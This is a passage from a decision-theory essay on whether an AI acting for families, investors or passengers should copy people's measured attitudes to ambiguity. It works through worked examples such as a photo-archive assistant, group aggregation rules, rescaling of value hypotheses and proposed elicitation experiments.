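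The difference grows with the number of bets. Over 100 bets on the unknown mixture, every number of wins from 0 to 100 is equally likely. For the rescue centre, this would mean that all 100 rescues depend on the same untested equipment, whose success rate could be anything. The bolder rule would still save 150 people on average, but its chance of saving fewer than 100 would be about 34 per cent instead of 0.04 per cent.

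Halevy and Feltkamp write about urns, used cars and similar purchases, so applying their result to value hypotheses is an inference. The inference assumes only that one unknown fact affects many choices. But the result does not prove that designers should be cautious, because a risk-neutral person is indifferent between the urns. Correlated errors do remove the near-certainty of doing better by maximising expected value, which was Thoma's reason for calling caution unreasonable. A designer who still wants to maximise expected value needs another argument, such as the one from the sure-thing principle.

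Most real cases probably lie between the two columns of the table. Families differ, but the developer does not know what share of them treasure every picture. Suppose the developer thinks the share is equally likely to be 5 or 15 per cent. For a single family, the probability is still 10 per cent and deleting is still worth 4.4. Across a million families, deleting is worth about 6.9 per family if the share is 5 per cent and 1.9 if it is 15 per cent. Individual differences average out across that many families, but the uncertainty about the share remains, so the chance that deleting does worse than the folder, which is worth 3, is close to a half.

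A user cannot see this ignorance, because their own risk is 10 per cent whether or not other families share it. A developer therefore cannot learn how to treat an error that would affect all users at once by copying each user's b. But the developer can often reduce the uncertainty. It could move pictures to the folder for 200 families and count those who want every picture back. The count would be about 10 in one case and 30 in the other, provided that the families notice and answer.

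A developer could also have different copies of the AI act differently. Halevy and Feltkamp point out that someone who alternates between betting on red and black from an urn with an unknown mixture faces less spread in winnings than someone betting on an urn with a known one, because a mixture that is bad for red is good for black. This works for an AI only if its possible actions go wrong under different value hypotheses. Often nobody knows how closely people's wishes are related, and that uncertainty may itself trouble them. *No Two Experiments Are Identical* (Epstein and Halevy, 2014) identifies choices that reveal an aversion to not knowing how alike two urns are.

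### One number for a group

When an AI makes one decision for several people, it cannot use a different setting for each of them. Suppose five relatives jointly own the photo archive. Their pessimism weights are 0, 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, and none has any optimism weight. The AI moves the pictures instead of deleting them if b is above 0.032.

| Rule | Group's b | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
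| Median | 0.02 | Deletes |
| Average | 0.074 | Moves |
| Most cautious relative | 0.30 | Moves |

The median follows the choice three of the five would make and ignores how strongly the others feel. The average reflects the strength of their feelings, but a single measurement error can change the decision. If the last relative's true weight were 0.03 rather than the measured 0.30, the average would fall to 0.02 and the AI would delete the pictures. Taking the highest reading is even worse when the readings are noisy. The Dutch panel's figures imply errors of roughly 0.13 in a single session's aversion index, so the highest of five readings from neutral people would average about 0.15, which is how averse the panel's averse type appeared.

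Philosophers have defended versions of these rules. According to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Scharding thinks that honouring everyone's attitude to public risks would be unworkable, and proposes that a public risk is justifiable if someone with the population's average attitude would accept it. Buchak's default, the most cautious reasonable attitude, is closer to following the most cautious relative, but it does not depend on who is in the group.

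Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, supports the default with the example of an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat will cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonising, while ice does little harm or good in either case. She thinks we should apply ice, even if we would choose heat for ourselves, and that learning that most people would take the risk should not change our minds if a sizeable minority would not. But if we were buying him ice cream, the fact that most people prefer chocolate would be a good reason to buy it.

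Her explanation is that a bad result needs more justification than a good one. If the heat causes agony, "it might have been a spasm" sounds like a poor excuse. But missing out on relief needs some justification too, so we should not just guard against the worst case. In her theory, a person can give the better outcomes less weight than their probability. In one of her illustrations, the best outcomes, with total probability p, get a weight of p², so in an even gamble the worse result counts for 3/4 and the better one for 1/4. If heat scores 10 for a spasm and 0 for a pulled muscle, while ice scores 4 and 6, heat is the better choice under this weighting only if the chance of a spasm is above about 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under expected value.

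The default concerns risk, but Stefansson has extended it to ambiguity, which he treats as a kind of risk. An AI that followed the extended default would assume the highest reasonable b for anyone whose attitude it did not know, though somebody would still have to decide which values of b are reasonable.

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* criticises Buchak for not explaining why people may fault us for too much boldness but not for too much caution. Hecht thinks boldness can be right when only a gamble offers a vulnerable person any chance of a minimally decent life. Jonker thinks vulnerability calls for caution instead, at least when nobody knows the person's attitude.

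Buchak's larger aim is a theory of how to share benefits fairly, and she applies the same default to people who must choose a society without knowing which place in it they will occupy. She concludes that the worse off should count for more than the better off. People tend to overweight unlikely good results as well as unlikely bad ones, so using their median or typical attitude instead would also give extra weight to the very best off. The average Dutch weights include some optimism as well as pessimism, so a developer who used them to divide benefits among users would give more weight to the best off and the worst off than to those in the middle.

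Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020), objects that Buchak's method can go against everyone's preferences and can guarantee a worse distribution. An invented case with the p² weights shows how it can guarantee a worse distribution. Under plan P, a coin decides whether two people get 0 and 40 or 100 each. Under plan Q, they get 12 each or 101 each. Q's distribution is better however the coin lands, since 0 and 40 score 10 against Q's 12, and 101 each beats 100 each. But someone who is equally likely to be either person, and doesn't know how the coin will land, faces four equally likely results, weighted 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16 from worst to best. P then scores 37.5 and Q 34.25, so the method favors P. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, challenges the earlier assumption that people in this position should reason as if they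 had an equal chance of being anyone.

### When everyone agrees and the result is worse

In 2020 the philosopher Simon Blessenohl argued that doing what everyone prefers can go wrong when people's attitudes to risk differ. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) describes his dilemma as a choice we must sometimes make between an option that everybody likes less and one that is sure to turn out worse. A developer therefore may not be able to avoid choosing one number by letting the AI do whatever all its principals prefer.

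Suppose an AI manages investments for Ann and Bob. One of them will own shares in a new company, and the other will get a savings account. The shares will be worth 10 to their owner if the company succeeds and 0 if it fails. Ann and Bob both put the odds of success at about even, but they have little evidence, so the odds are ambiguous. The account would be worth 4 to Ann or 6 to Bob.

| | The company succeeds | The company fails |
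|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Ann 4, Bob 10 | Ann 4, Bob 0 |
| Plan 2 | Ann 10, Bob 6 | Ann 0, Bob 6 |

Ann has a pessimism weight of 0.3 and no optimism weight, so she scores the shares at 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 and would rather have the account. Bob has an optimism weight of 0.3 and no pessimism weight, so he scores the shares at 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5 and would rather have them. Both therefore prefer plan 1. But under either plan, whoever has the shares ends up with 10 if the company succeeds and 0 if it fails, while the other person gets 6 under plan 2 and only 4 under plan 1. An AI that cares how people end up, but not who ends up with what, must choose plan 2 against both their preferences.

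The conflict depends on their different attitudes. If both were neutral, both would prefer plan 2, and if both had Ann's attitude, they would disagree about the plans. Nissan-Rozen and Fiat have used a result of this kind to argue that people who choose for others should at least sometimes apply a single attitude, either neutral or averse. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* suggests looking at the complaints people could make. Here, that could mean asking how the AI's developer would answer Ann. If plan 1 leaves her with 4 when she could have had 10, the developer can tell her that she preferred the safer option. If plan 2 leaves her with nothing, the developer can't give her that answer.

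Conflicts can remain even if everyone has the same attitude. Suppose Ann and Bob both have a b of 0.3. Ann's shares are worth 10 if the summer is wet and nothing if it is dry, and Bob's are the reverse. Each scores their own shares at 3.5 and would swap them for a sure 4. But together the shares are worth 10 whatever the weather, while the two sure sums total 8. An AI that applied the same b to the couple's total would keep the shares against both their wishes. Both would be content if they could split the proceeds and get 5 each, but many things people care about, such as treasured pictures, cannot be split like that.

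Disagreement about the odds causes further trouble. A society can respect people's unanimous preferences before the uncertainty resolves, or it can respect their preferences afterwards while also choosing consistently. Mongin and Pivato (2018) report that these two approaches are compatible under risk but not under uncertainty. For instance, if Ann is sure that the summer will be wet and Bob is sure that it will be dry, both will welcome a bet with each other, although the bet cannot change their combined wealth and one of them must lose.

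Zuber and Fleurbaey (2022), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, find that no way of evaluating outcomes can be rational, respect individual preferences and ignore people's risk attitudes when there is no risk. They add that this matters especially when some people's preferences are unknown. Developers will normally be in that situation, since a single session reveals little about anyone's attitude.

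### Choosing for other people

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* describes a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which found that the risky choices people make for others have little to do with their predictions of what those others would choose. People don't consistently apply their own attitude to risk either, but become more cautious in some settings and bolder in others. This counts against the view that people ordinarily expect a representative to defer to those they represent, although people may be falling short of their own standards. It also doesn't support Buchak's cautious default as a description of common practice.

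People may also want an agent to choose differently for them than they would choose for themselves. A cautious woman might be happy for a bolder adviser to handle her money. Her matching probabilities would not reveal this, so a developer who relies on them should at least ask whether she wants the AI to share her attitude.

The case for deferring to a user is weakest when other people bear the risk, as with the speeding driver. In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3 per cent chance of killing one person who is stumbling beside the road, or change lanes, with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two people in another car. Its passenger is safe either way. Thoma suggests that many people would stay in lane to rule out killing two. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people, compared with about 200 for changing lanes.

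The passenger is not risking anything of her own. The person beside the road wants the car to move, and the two people in the other car want it to stay. Her aversion to the larger accident is an opinion about how to weigh their lives against each other, and owning the car gives her no special right to settle that. Thoma notes that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was hers to make. A user's attitude may reasonably govern losses that she bears herself or that others have agreed to let her risk. For other losses, the limit should come from people who can answer for everyone affected, such as regulators.

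Many cases are less stark. A woman who is neutral about ambiguity may install the photo assistant on an archive she shares with her brother, whose attitude the AI does not know. If the pictures were hers alone, the AI could delete the near-duplicates. Her consent does not cover his pictures, so the AI should ask him or, failing that, use a cautious default. An AI with any b above 0.032 keeps the pictures in the archive. In the earlier case of the failing drive, an AI with b below about 0.8 saves the pictures by copying them to an outside company's servers. A default between these figures would protect the brother in both cases, so a developer would not need to decide exactly how cautious a reasonable person can be.

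## What a copied attitude does when the uncertainty is about values

Suppose a developer has decided whose attitude to copy and has measured it as well as anyone can. An AI that turns the aversion index A and the insensitivity index L into a pessimism weight b and an optimism weight a can still do things that hardly any principal would want.

### Turning the indices into weights

The weights follow from the straight line that von Gaudecker and colleagues fit to each person's matching probabilities:

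b = L/2 + A

a = L/2 - A

The conversion also assumes that people follow expected utility when they know the odds. If someone overrates long shots even with known odds, the weights won't reflect that.

In one session of the Dutch panel, the median A was 0.028 and the median L was 0.6. These medians give b ≈ 0.33 and a ≈ 0.27, which leaves a weight of only 0.4 on the expected value. The table keeps L at 0.6 and varies A.

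| Position in the panel | A | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | -0.22 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| 25th percentile | -0.057 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Median | 0.028 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 75th percentile | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 95th percentile | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

These rows are only illustrations. The person with the median A need not have the median L. In this model, the absolute value of a person's A cannot exceed half her L, so people with an extreme A tend to have a high L. Noise also spreads the single-session percentiles too far apart. The medians for all sessions combined give weights of about 0.30 and 0.23, which is not very different.

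### An unlikely prize

In the photo archive, the three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and moving the near-duplicates to a folder is worth 3 under each. Suppose the AI could instead buy printed albums of the entire archive. The albums would be a small waste, worth -1, if the family wants space or order, and would be worth 30 if they treasure every picture.

The expected value of ordering the albums is 0.6 × (-1) + 0.3 × (-1) + 0.1 × 30 = 2.1, so an AI that uses expected value prefers the folder. An AI that uses maximin also prefers the folder, because the worst value of the albums is -1. But an AI that uses the median person's weights values the albums at 0.4 × 2.1 + 0.328 × (-1) + 0.272 × 30, or about 8.7, so it orders them. It does so despite a 0.9 probability that the family doesn't want them, because with these weights a 10 per cent chance of delight counts as much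 as a known 31 per cent chance.

With L at 0.6, the AI turns the albums down only if A is above about 0.21, which in the table is true only at the 95th percentile. The result isn't caused by using separate medians either. The next table uses the average A and L for each of the four types that von Gaudecker and colleagues found, so each row describes one group of people.

| Type | b | a | Score for the albums | Score for deleting near-duplicates |
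|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near neutral | 0.14 | 0.14 | 5.6 | -1.0 |
| Averse | 0.51 | 0.21 | 6.3 | -16.9 |
| Seeking | 0.27 | 0.37 | 11.7 | -5.3 |
| Erratic | 0.27 | 0.20 | 6.8 | -6.6 |

Since the folder scores 3, an AI that copied any of the four types, even the averse one, would order the albums. All four would also refuse to delete the near-duplicates, whereas an AI using expected value would delete them. Economists find the same pattern in bets, where people avoid unlikely losses and chase unlikely gains. A developer who copied people's attitudes to make an AI more careful would get one that is careful about deletion but also eager to pursue unlikely gains.

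The straight line may not describe people well at a probability of 0.1. The panel's least likely event was a fall of more than 5 per cent in the stock index, which people thought had happened in 22 per cent of past half-years. Their average matching probability for it was 0.36, as the median weights imply. For a one-in-ten chance, the urn survey by Dimmock and colleagues is a better guide. The average answer was 0.22, at which the albums would be worth about 5.8, but the median answer was 0.10, at which they are worth 2.1 and the AI leaves them alone. So the typical person may be less fond of long shots than her converted weights suggest. If so, the error comes from extending a line fitted to more likely events.

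### Searching many actions

The albums example involves one action that somebody thought of. A capable AI may be an optimiser, a system that searches a great many actions for the one with the highest score, and copied optimism is much more dangerous in such a system.

Suppose the AI's list includes a strange hypothesis about the family with a probability of 0.001, and the AI considers 1,000 unusual actions. Each is worth -1 under all the other hypotheses. Under the strange one, their values follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10, so the best of them will typically be worth about 32. That action's expected value is about -0.97, but with the median weights it scores about 8, well above the folder's 3. The AI therefore picks an action that it thinks is 99.9 per cent likely to do a little harm. About one in twelve of the candidates would beat the folder. Under the expected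 value rule, an action would need to be worth about 4,000 under the strange hypothesis to beat it.

The AI also has to estimate how good each action would be. If it overestimates an action's value under the strange hypothesis by 10, the expected value rises by 0.01, but the copied score rises by about 2.7. A search for the highest score will tend to find the actions with the largest errors of this kind, and those errors will be larger when the search covers more actions.

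Copying the pessimism weight along with the optimism helps little, because each of these actions has a worst value of only -1. Pessimism only stops actions that would be terrible under some hypothesis on the list, so it cannot stop one whose harms are small or whose serious harm nobody listed.

These problems do not trouble the people whose attitudes the AI copies. A person who treats a one-in-ten chance of €20 like a known 31 per cent chance might give up a 30 per cent chance of €20 for it, and so lose €4 on average. She also chooses between two options set by a researcher, and cannot search for a thousand more.

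### Uncertain events and uncertain prizes

In the experiments, people know what €20 is worth to them but not whether the stock market will rise or a ball will be purple. Matching probabilities rely on the prize having a known value, because it has to be the same in both bets. The family's AI is in almost the opposite position, since it may know exactly which files will disappear but not whether that is a gain or a loss. When two value hypotheses disagree about this, there is no common prize to use in both bets.

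A defender of copying could reply that what the family wants is also a fact, and that the AI is as ignorant of it as the Dutch participants were of the next six months on the stock market. This is a fair point when the family knows what it wants and hasn't told the AI, but it is weaker when the family hasn't decided. The market's result also becomes known eventually and the winners are paid, while the family may never learn how it would have felt about the pictures it lost.

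The way people describe doubts about their values suggests that they often haven't decided what they value. In *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, a psychology dissertation, Theisen (2024) studied doubts about moral questions, such as how much to sacrifice for an abusive parent. In one study, most participants understood being unsure as ambivalence. In a second, which used a more precise version of the question, more than two-thirds of the answers described it as uncertainty about the participants' own values or their culture's. Few described it as uncertainty about an objective moral fact, and participants' most common aim in resolving it was to learn about themselves. If someone is torn, a probability of 0.1 that she treasures every picture may not correspond to any hidden fact about her. An AI that gives that possibility more or less weight is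 then answering a question she hasn't yet answered herself.

There is better evidence that people separate doubt about facts from doubt about values, though not completely. Theisen and Markus Germar wrote a questionnaire and gave it to 265 people, each of whom described a moral question they were unsure about. The answers fell into three groups: a lack of information, unclear consequences, and uncertainty about the values themselves. They then gave 402 other people eight invented dilemmas each, varying how reliable the facts were and how strongly the values conflicted. Unreliable facts mostly raised doubts about the facts, and conflicting values mostly raised doubts about values, but each also raised the other kind of doubt somewhat.

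People may also judge mistakes about values differently from mistakes about facts. Theisen and James Andow asked 251 people how much they blamed a wrongdoer, then told them that he had sincerely believed the act was right. In the most sympathetic version, he had examined his view carefully and the available evidence had misled him. Blame fell slightly, but no more than it did in a control condition. In an earlier experiment by Monroe and Malle, people did reduce blame when they learned that an act was unintentional. This evidence concerns right and wrong, not a family's taste in photographs, and no participant was judging an AI. Still, it is a reason to doubt that someone who tolerates an AI's unlucky mistakes about facts will equally tolerate its unlucky mistakes about her values.

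*Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2018) distinguishes an attitude to risk about facts from an attitude to risk about values, and allows the two to differ. Ordinary expected value theory is neutral to risk about values, but takes its attitude to factual risk from the competing views about what is valuable. Dietrich and Jabarian conditionally defend a theory that takes both attitudes from those views, because it respects what the person believes about risk "rather than imposing an ad-hoc risk attitude". For the archive, that would mean including the family's caution in each hypothesis about its values. If the family treasures every picture, it may also hate any gamble with them, and if it only wants space, it may not care. A weight taken from stock market bets and applied to all the hypotheses would not be based on the attitude to risk in any of them.

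### Units and zero points

The photo example also assumes that the hypotheses share one scale, but the family's choices don't guarantee this. If we multiply every value under a hypothesis by ten, or add 50 to each, the hypothesis still describes a family with the same preferences, including preferences between gambles.

Philosophers have met this problem in work on moral uncertainty, where a person is unsure which moral theory is right. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) defends a form of the expected value rule only for theories that measure the differences between options in comparable units. *Against Moral Hedging* (Nissan-Rozen, 2015) denies that such comparisons between theories mean anything. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) has one chapter on the comparisons and another on variance voting, a method for theories that lack a common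 unit, which rescales each theory so that its values have the same spread over the available options.

Rescaling the three photo hypotheses in this way, with deletion, the folder and the albums as the options, changes everything.

| Action | Median copied weights, original values | Expected value, rescaled | Median copied weights, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete near-duplicates | -8.6 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
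| Move to folder | 3.0 | -0.14 | -0.08 |
| Order albums | 8.7 | -0.90 | -0.44 |

On the original values, the AI with copied weights ranks the albums first and deletion last. After rescaling, the AI uses the same weights but ranks deletion first and the albums last, because the family's horror at losing treasured pictures now counts only as much as its mild preferences about disk space. Neither ranking follows from anything the family did in an experiment.

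Rescaling also lets the AI change how much a hypothesis counts by adding a dreadful action to the menu that it would never take, such as wiping the drive, because the spread of the hypothesis's values depends on the menu. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) tested several voting systems on simulated agents with conflicting ethical theories, using variants of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it. No system was best in every respect.

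The expected value rule needs hypotheses to share a unit, and a copied attitude that puts any weight on the worst or best case also needs them to share a zero. Suppose the developer adds 50 to every value under the hypothesis that the family treasures every picture. Each action's expected value rises by 5, so the expected value rule ranks them as before. But deletion is now worth 10, 8 and 10 under the three hypotheses, so its worst value is 8. An AI with b at 0.2 and a at 0 now scores deletion at 9.1 and the folder at 7.0, so it deletes the near-duplicates. On the original values, it scored deletion at about -4.5.

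A developer could set the zero point by giving the archive as it stands today a value of 0 under every hypothesis, so that a negative number always means a loss. This fits Marklund and colleagues' proposal to define catastrophe by what an AI takes away. The choice seems sensible, but the developer is the one making it, and it can matter more than any difference between two principals' measured attitudes. The question doesn't arise in the experiments, because winning €20 is the best result and winning nothing is the worst, whichever event people bet on.

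### The list of hypotheses

The worst and best values also depend on how somebody wrote the list. Suppose a developer decides that "the family treasures every picture" is too coarse and splits it in two. With probability 0.09 the family is fond of its pictures, and with probability 0.01 they are all it has left of a relative who died. Deletion is worth -30 in the first case and -130 in the second, and the albums are worth 20 and 120. The averages are still -40 and 30, so no expected value changes. With the median weights, however, the score for deletion drops from -8.6 to -38.2 and the score for the albums rises from 8.7 to 33.2, although the AI's evidence about the family is the same.

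Ellsberg's three-colour urn allows exactly 61 possible mixtures, but there is no such natural list of possible human wishes. A more imaginative developer will think of stranger families of wishes, so the extremes the AI considers will be further apart.

A developer could drop hypotheses below some minimum probability, much as Cohen and Hutter's agent ignores its least likely models. But with a minimum of 0.02, the AI would drop the bereaved-family hypothesis after the split. The worst value of deletion would then be -30 instead of -40, so describing the danger in more detail would make the AI less careful about it.

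### Experiments on uncertain values

Direct measurements would settle some of this, but no known experiment estimates how much weight people give to the worst or best case when they are unsure what is valuable. Theisen wrote in 2024 that descriptive models of choice under this kind of uncertainty "largely remain a desideratum".

Several studies come close to measuring people's attitudes to uncertainty about values. Song, Shou and colleagues (2023), in *Moral judgments under uncertainty*, varied the risk and ambiguity in dilemmas about killing one person to save five, but their participants were uncertain about a fact, namely how many people would live. Jabarian (2023), in *Opérationnaliser l'incertitude morale*, used surveys to try to establish that people are uncertain about values, which has to be done before their attitude to that uncertainty can be measured. Costa-Gomes and Schoenegger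 (2023), in *Charitable Giving under Normative Uncertainty*, studied how experts' moral advice affects donations. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, whose article the Dutch research programme BEHAVE describes, modelled an AI that is uncertain between moral views while making transport policy. Their model concerns the AI's uncertainty, not people's attitudes to their own.

The closest design is in *Ethical decision-making under empirical and moral uncertainty* (2020), where Theisen, Germar and Funke planned to test whether 200 students' moral judgments follow something like expected value, with the probability a person gives each moral view multiplied by how good the act is on that view. In a follow-up plan, *Taking moral uncertainty into account* (2021), they reported that a person's degree of moral uncertainty seemed to change how her belief in consequentialism (judging acts by their results)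 affected her judgments, and they planned to test this again with simpler dilemmas. Even if the effect holds up, it would not yet give a pessimism weight.

Theisen also explains why ordinary moral dilemmas cannot measure people's attitudes to value uncertainty. In a study by Guzmán and colleagues, people often chose a compromise between two extreme options when one was available. They may have thought the compromise was right, or they may have been unsure which extreme was right and hedged. The design cannot separate how sure people are of a moral consideration from how much it matters to them. An experiment that did measure these attitudes would have to separate the two and also isolate how much people mind not knowing.

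Such an experiment would still need larger stakes. The scoring rule applies the same weights whether the stake is €20 or a family's only pictures of a dead relative, and the Dutch panel tested only the €20 stake.

### Copying aversion without insensitivity

One repair is to copy A and leave out L, because in the Dutch panel A carried over from the stock market to the weather better than L did. Average L was also about 0.05 higher for the weather. If L mostly reflects how much ambiguity someone perceives in a subject, an AI that copies it would apply her ignorance of the Amsterdam stock index to her photographs.

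But A cannot stand on its own, because in the model it can never exceed half of L. The smallest L that allows a positive A is 2A, which makes b equal to 2A and a equal to 0. For the median person b is then about 0.056. Bets at even odds still show her aversion exactly, but the optimism is gone. The albums score about 1.9, as does deletion, and the AI moves the near-duplicates to the folder. (Setting a to 0 and keeping b at 0.33 would also stop the albums, but the AI would then act like someone whose matching probability at even odds is 0.34, when hers is 0.47.)

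This is probably the best simple way to copy anyone's attitude, but it gives optimism weights to people with a negative A, who made up more than a quarter of the panel. An AI that copied an A below about -0.016 would order the albums, so the developer needs to reject these people's attitudes and set a to 0. The AI also spares the near-duplicates only if A is above 0.016, and an estimate from a single session misses a person's lasting A by far more than that.

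Keeping A fixed also conflicts with learning. Von Gaudecker and colleagues point out that people who fully trust their probabilities must have an A of 0. A copied b should therefore shrink as the AI comes to trust its own probabilities. A developer could cap b at the amount of ambiguity the AI's evidence warrants, but then the evidence, rather than the copied attitude, would set the weight wherever the cap applied.

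If the developer sets the total extra weight from evidence and copies only how people split it between the worst and best cases, the AI still takes long shots. The median indices put about 45 per cent of the total on the best case, so the AI orders the albums whenever the total is above about 0.08.

### Asking about uncertain values

A developer could instead ask people about the kind of uncertainty the AI will face, starting with the values themselves. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins suggests asking how much a person desires an option, supposing that a moral theory is true, instead of how much value the theory gives the option. He proposes this to fix both the missing common scale and "swamping", in which a theory with enormous stakes overwhelms all the others. For the archive, the AI could ask the mother how strongly she would want it to leave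 the pictures alone if it turned out that she treasured them all. She could compare her answers under the different suppositions because they would all be her own, although she may be bad at imagining feelings she does not have.

The attitude could come from a version of the matching task. Suppose the developer tells her that about 10 in 100 families like hers later regretted letting an AI delete near-duplicates, but that this is a guess and nobody has counted. She then considers other groups, where somebody did count the regrets, and picks the one whose odds she finds as acceptable as the guess. The possible loss is the same on both sides, as the prize is in a normal matching task. If she picks 20 in 100, she is treating the guessed risk as if it were twice as high. If she also picks 52 in 100 to match a guess of 50, the scoring rule gives a b of 0.12 and an a of 0.08.

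Counting families also avoids describing doubts about values in percentages, which Theisen warns may confuse people who don't think of values as facts. But it replaces the respondent's own doubt with a question about other people, which she may find irrelevant if she simply hasn't made up her mind. Her answers would also be hypothetical. A developer could make them real by letting the AI act on a few folders and keeping hidden copies for a month, though the copies would remove the permanent loss that makes the decision hard.

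With a b of 0.12 and an a of 0.08, the AI leaves the near-duplicates alone, since deleting them scores about -0.5. It still orders the albums, which score about 4.0, compared with 3 for the folder. The developer can describe that choice to her in plain words before the AI makes it. If she doesn't want the albums, her refusal is better evidence than the weights, because it concerns the kind of decision the AI will make for her.
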